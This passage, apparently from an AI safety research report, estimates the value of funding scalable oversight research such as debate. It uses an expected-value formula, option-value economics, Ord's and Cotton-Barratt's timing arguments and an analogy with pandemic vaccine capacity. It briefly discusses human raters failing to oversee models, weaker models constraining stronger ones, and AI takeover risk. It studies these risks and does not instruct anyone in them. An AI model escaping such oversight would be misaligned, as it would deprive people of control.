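The probabilities are multiplied because the method has value only if every condition is met. For example, a method that works perfectly is worth nothing if no laboratory uses it. The formula includes 1 − j because early research adds nothing if laboratories would have had the method in time without it.

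The illustrative values give 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.045, so V is 0.045 × L − C. The research then breaks even when the loss (L) is about 22 times the cost (C). These values are placeholders, and the evidence leaves room to disagree about how far raters have already fallen behind (q), how well oversight methods cope with a wide capability gap (w), whether a laboratory could quickly start using a method it had never run (a), and how much of the inventing could be done by AI systems at short notice (j).

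| Assumptions | Value of the research | Break-even ratio of L to C |
|---|---|---|
| All values as above | 0.045 × L − C | 22 |
| The method probably won't work (w = 0.1) | 0.011 × L − C | 89 |
| Somebody would almost certainly invent it anyway (j = 0.9) | 0.006 × L − C | 167 |
| Both | 0.0015 × L − C | 667 |

C has to include the good that specialists in debate would have done on other projects. Otherwise, if L is a catastrophe that kills millions of people, even the last row seems to justify almost any research budget, and the same reasoning would justify almost any other project with a small chance of preventing the catastrophe. Suppose the specialists could reduce the expected loss by 0.02 × L if they worked on monitoring. Debate research would still be the better choice if it reduced the expected loss by 0.045 × L, but not if it reduced it by only 0.011 × L, however large L is.

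The formula also gives the value of a whole research programme, while most funders decide whether to pay for a little more of one. If an extra project raised w from 0.40 to 0.41, it would add about 0.001 × L. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 would add as much as raising w from 0.4 to 0.48. A trial that made laboratories more ready to use debate could therefore be worth as much as a sizeable improvement in debate itself.

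The formula may understate V because it counts a failed method as worthless, although the project may leave behind test questions and trained people. It also omits risk compensation, which would be subtracted from V and could make it negative even if the research were free.

### Why the probabilities may not be independent

Multiplying the four numbers is correct if each one is conditional on those before it. Then w is the chance that the method works given that raters have failed, and a is the chance that laboratories adopt it given that raters have failed and the method works. If somebody estimates each number separately, the product is correct only if the numbers are independent. Independence requires three assumptions, none of which is likely to hold. The method would have to be as likely to work whether or not raters had failed, laboratories would have to be as likely to adopt a broken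 method as a working one, and a method's commercial appeal could not affect both its adoption and the chance that somebody else invents it.

Human raters are most likely to fail if models improve very quickly, which is also when oversight methods are most likely to break. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that safeguards in which weaker, trusted models constrain stronger ones, including by generating training signals, will be less effective if capabilities rise rapidly.

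Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely. Under slow progress q is 0.1 and w is 0.7, while under fast progress q is 0.5 and w is 0.1. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.12. But the chance that raters fail and the method works is 0.07 under slow progress and 0.05 under fast progress, which averages to 0.06. The negative correlation between q and w therefore cuts the value of the research in half, from 0.045 × L to 0.0225 × L.

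Commercial appeal raises both a and j. A method that improves products is likely to be adopted, but laboratories are also likely to find it themselves. If half of all methods have a = 0.9 and j = 0.5, and the other half have a = 0.1 and j = 0, the averages match the illustrative values, but the value of the research falls to 0.033 × L.

The link between w and a probably raises the value, because a laboratory that tests a method before adopting it is more likely to adopt one that works. If the chance of adoption is 0.8 for working methods, the value rises to 0.072 × L. Some of these links raise the value and others lower it, so 0.045 is not obviously too high or too low, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two even if every average were correct.

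### The value of waiting

If a laboratory spends three years perfecting debate and its models turn out to need a different oversight method, it can't recover the researchers' time. Economists have studied this kind of decision since 1974, when *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry) introduced what became known as quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

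The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. Keeping the forest for good will turn out to be worth either 320 or 60, but nobody yet knows which. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in total. Suppose that 320 and 60 are equally likely and that clearing the forest at once is worth 200.

- Keeping the forest for good is worth 190 on average.
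- Clearing it now is worth 200.
- Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable (320) and clear it if it doesn't (140).

An owner who compared only the first two figures would clear the forest and lose 30. That 30 is the quasi-option value. It favors waiting but doesn't settle the decision. If clearing the forest now were worth 250, the owner should clear it, even though the decision is irreversible and more information is coming. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) makes this point against a critic who had confused the value of the information with the net benefit of keeping the land.

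Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), an approach known as real options. Suppose a factory costs 80 to build and makes one item a year. The item sells for 10 this year, and next year its price will change permanently to either 15 or 5, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 30 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about 39, even though the firm loses the first year's sales. Dixit and Pindyck count giving up the chance to wait as part of the cost of investing now.

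*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argues that the two approaches are formally equivalent, though the OECD chapter cites later work that distinguishes between them. In both, waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act afterwards.

Oversight research may fail the second condition. The OECD chapter describes the same difficulty with climate change, where both the spending on emissions cuts and the warming that builds up during a delay are irreversible. A funder who waits to see which oversight method is best avoids wasting money on the wrong one, but if raters fail in the meantime, the harm may be impossible to undo.

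### Choosing between two methods

A small example shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose that raters will certainly fail and that one of two methods, each equally likely, will fit the models of that time. Developing a method takes 1 unit of resources, and having the right one ready is worth 10 units.

- Developing one method now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
- Developing both now is worth 10 − 2 = 8.
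- Waiting to learn which method fits, and then developing only that one, is worth 9 × (1 − h), where h is the chance that the need comes first.

If h were zero, waiting would be best, because it saves the cost of the wrong method. But waiting saves only 1 and puts 9 at risk, so it beats developing both methods only if h is below about 0.11. It beats developing just one if h is below about 0.56. So a funder who can afford only one method may be right to wait even when a richer funder should start on both.

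The funder could also develop one method now and add the other later if the first turns out to be wrong. This is worth 8.5 − 4.5h, which is never more than the best of the other choices. Saving the money is better when h is low, and developing both methods is better when h is high.

In the insurance argument, h is the chance that lead time exceeds warning time for a funder who waits. An 11% threshold looks demanding for a method like debate, which researchers have been developing for more than eight years. But the threshold depends heavily on assuming that the need is certain. If raters might never fail, a funder who waits could also learn whether anyone needs a method.

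| Chance that the need arises | Value of having the right method | Waiting is best if h is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 11% |
| 30% | 10 | 63% |
| 100% | 100 | 1% |
| 30% | 100 | 6% |

With a 30% chance of need and moderate stakes, waiting is better unless h, the chance that the need arrives before laboratories could develop a method, is above 50%. If the stakes are ten times higher, starting now is better whenever h is above 6%. So people who agree on how quickly laboratories could develop a method may still disagree about whether to start, because they differ on how much harm failing raters could do.

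### Learning by waiting and learning by trying

The example also assumes that researchers will learn which method fits just by waiting. If they don't, they will face the same uncertainty later, and their best option will be to develop both methods then. That is worth 8 × (1 − h), which is no more than developing both now is worth.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not anybody acts, from dependent learning, where only acting produces it. Offshore oil is an example of the second kind. Nobody can be sure how much a field holds without drilling exploratory wells, so the uncertainty is a reason to drill some. They think independent learning is more common in decisions about land, since a biologist can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing it.

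Laboratories will go on building more capable models whether or not anyone studies debate, so a funder who delays oversight research will still learn what those models can do without paying for it. But it took oversight research to discover the problem of obfuscated arguments and to learn which kind of assistance suited Google DeepMind's raters.

Dependent learning, where what the funder learns depends on what it does, favours a small early trial. Suppose spending 0.2 now would show which of the two methods fits. The funder could then develop only that one, spending 1.2 in total, and end up with 8.8, compared with 8 for developing both. The trial would also be better than waiting unless h was below about 2%.

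The minimum cost of an informative trial then matters, as Fisher and Hanemann stress in the case of development. If only a full training run could show which method fits, and that run cost as much as developing a method, the funder would end up with 8, the same as from developing both. Experiments with small models are cheap but less informative than trials on a laboratory's own tasks.

### Ord's case for later work

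In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks when different kinds of work on humanity's largest risks are most useful. He identifies one broad reason to work later and four to work earlier.

- **Nearsightedness** favours later work. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Somebody could spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then find that another kind mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.
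- **Course setting** favours earlier work, because a field that is heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it turns round sooner.
- **Self-improvement** does too. A skill that somebody learns at the start of a career is useful for longer.
- **Growth** means using work now to produce more work later, for instance by raising money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work.
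- **Serial depth** matters when each stage has to be complete before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord concluded that people should begin with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do most research on specific risks later. He guessed that specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

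The formula already includes much of his discount for early research. Research on the wrong approach lowers w, and research that somebody else would have done raises j. If the values chosen for w and j already account for how early the research is, dividing the result by ten as well would count much of the discount twice.

Ord's guess also assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts whose median answer gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers. His advice looks sound for a wait that long. In 2014 nobody could have designed an oversight protocol for chatbots trained on raters' judgements, because RLHF was three years away and the chatbots were even further off.

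By late 2026 researchers can test oversight methods on models that already do much of the work people will need to supervise, so they are far less nearsighted about what will be needed. Early work to grow the field is worth less if the need is close, because new recruits take years to train. Serial depth, the fact that some work has to be done in sequence, may matter more. Ord was least sure of this factor, partly because examples from business suggested that it justified a head start of a couple of years at most. Work on debate has already taken much longer than that, though researchers spent some of the time waiting for capable models.

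Even in 2014, Ord made exceptions for early research that can show whether a specific risk is credible or earn a field the academic standing it needs to attract more people. A debate protocol that never reaches production might still be worth funding on those grounds, but the funder should judge it by what it teaches about the risk and whom it attracts to the field.

### Cotton-Barratt's case for earlier work

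Ord's argument is strongest when people know roughly when a risk will arrive. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers risks whose timing is uncertain in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If a risk might arrive early, only people working now can prepare for that, whereas many others will have a chance to prepare for a late arrival.

His model compares the problem of making AI safe if human-level AI arrives within twenty years ("soon") with the problem of making it safe if it arrives in the fifty years after that ("later"). Nobody knows how hard either problem is, so he assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. This means extra work matters less the more work there already is. If the soon problem will receive 100 researcher-years in total and the later one 1,000, one more researcher-year adds 1% to the work on the first and 0.1% to the work on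 the second.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the necessary ratios from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the soon problem, relative to the later one | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to the soon problem, relative to the later one | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work the later problem will receive, relative to the soon one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
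| Work already done on the later problem, relative to the soon one | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Extra work on the soon problem was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though the soon problem was much less likely to arise. This is mainly because the later problem was expected to receive ten times as much work.

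A second model assumes that work done today attracts more work, and that this growth continues until the need arrives. Multiplying the first and last medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so in this model work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

The estimates are too uncertain to show which problem is more valuable to work on. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure for every ratio and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt points out that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change it substantially. The safest conclusion is his weaker one, that neither problem is so much more valuable that the other should be ignored.

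His argument is a reason to favour scalable oversight methods that could be ready within a few years. If raters don't fail until 2040, a much larger field will have had time to prepare, probably with a lot of help from AI, and today's work will be a tiny share of the total. If they fail in 2028, today's researchers are nearly the only ones who can help. A funder might therefore reasonably concentrate on the early case even if they think it is less likely.

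Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would avoid this kind of work for a bad reason. If the early scenario is unlikely, those who prepare for it will probably look foolish afterwards, even if they were right to prepare. Anyone who developed a reserve method would likewise look foolish if raters never failed.

Forethought, a research organisation, revisited the question in a 2026 note that it describes as rough. The note compares how much good an effort could do if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. Forethought expects efforts to prevent a takeover by AI systems to do the most good if full automation is two to ten years away. People who can start technical or policy work immediately have the most effect if it is closer to two years away, while money has the most effect closer to ten, because new organisations take time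 to grow.

Forethought does not assume that the shortest timeline matters most. It estimates that, if people avoid a takeover, the future would be 30–50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Experienced oversight researchers may well be able to do that, but a philanthropist with a large budget and nobody to hire may not.

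### What it costs to prepare for a pandemic

Governments face a similar decision about vaccine factories. They can pay for spare capacity before anyone knows which virus the vaccines will target, or wait for a pandemic and then build as fast as possible. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates the value of each option in three steps.

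1. They estimated how often pandemics occur. Records of epidemics since 1600 show how common large ones are relative to small ones, and the last twenty years of those records show how frequent epidemics are now. A pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 has about a 1% chance of starting in any year.
2. They put a price on the harm by adding together deaths (at $1.3 million each), lost economic output and lost schooling. The world can expect to lose the equivalent of $712 billion a year.
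3. They compared a programme of advance investment with what would happen otherwise. Without it, the world would still hurry to build factories once a pandemic began, but shortages of equipment and materials would limit how many it could add. With it, the world could vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner.

The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. Some of that would replace spending during the pandemic, when building is more expensive, and the owners could rent out idle factories. The extra cost is therefore $35 billion in present value (future sums converted into today's money). The programme would prevent a further $539 billion in losses, for a net gain of $504 billion.

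That $539 billion is only about 6% of the $8.4 trillion that Glennerster and colleagues expect the next major pandemic to cost, so preparedness can be worth paying for even if it doesn't prevent most of a disaster. They also subtract what emergency building would achieve anyway, much as the term 1 − j does for oversight research.

The result holds under pessimistic assumptions. Glennerster and colleagues assume that vaccines can prevent only half of the remaining harm, to allow for better treatments, vaccine refusal and new technology that makes the factories obsolete. That share would have to fall to 3%, or pandemics would have to be twenty times rarer, before the programme became worse than waiting.

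They also spread the investment over two kinds of vaccine technology, for the same reason that a funder might develop two oversight methods. In their model, there is a 50% chance that both mRNA vaccines and older kinds succeed against a new virus, a 15% chance that only mRNA vaccines do, and a 15% chance that only the older kinds do. Having both therefore raises the chance of a working vaccine from 65% to 80%.

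Reserve capacity can also fail when it is needed. During Covid-19, contamination kept the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions from meeting its reserve contracts to supply Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Glennerster and colleagues therefore want the owners of reserve factories to make other vaccines between pandemics, which keeps the factories working and recovers some of the cost. Laboratories could similarly use oversight methods on ordinary work, as OpenAI does with its automated code reviewer. A method that proved useful there would have a lower C and probably a higher w.

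### Where the comparison breaks down

Vaccine factories are a much better understood investment than debate. It took two years from the discovery of Covid-19 to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world, and most of that time went on expanding production after scientists had found vaccines that worked. Glennerster and colleagues were mainly pricing extra capacity for a technology with a record of success. Debate is at an earlier stage, because nobody has shown that it works on frontier models. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, extends the economic case to research and development. That is closer to the situation of oversight research, though vaccine developers have decades of trials from which to estimate their chances of success.

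Adoption is easier to arrange for vaccines than for oversight methods. Vaccine companies have too little reason to build spare capacity. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, but in early 2021 the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society. A government can close that gap by paying a factory's owner to keep spare capacity ready. In contrast, funding research on an oversight method such as debate doesn't oblige any AI laboratory to use it.

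Oversight research might also speed up the progress that causes raters to fail, whereas building a vaccine factory doesn't bring the next pandemic closer. Glennerster and colleagues do consider a form of risk compensation, in which countries relax their precautions because they expect more vaccine. They think the effect would be small because a pandemic does so much harm even to countries that have vaccines. An AI laboratory may have less reason for restraint, since it would bear only part of the harm.

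The largest difference is in the evidence about frequency and harm. Glennerster and colleagues could draw on 476 recorded epidemics, but their estimate still depends heavily on disasters larger than any in the record. They cautiously assumed that no pandemic would kill a larger share of the world's population each year than the highest estimates for the 1918 flu. Without that limit, the gain from the programme rises from $504 billion to $1,255 billion. Nobody has a comparable record of what happens when raters fail on work that matters, and if the main danger is an unprecedented catastrophe, almost all of L comes from events for which there are no data.
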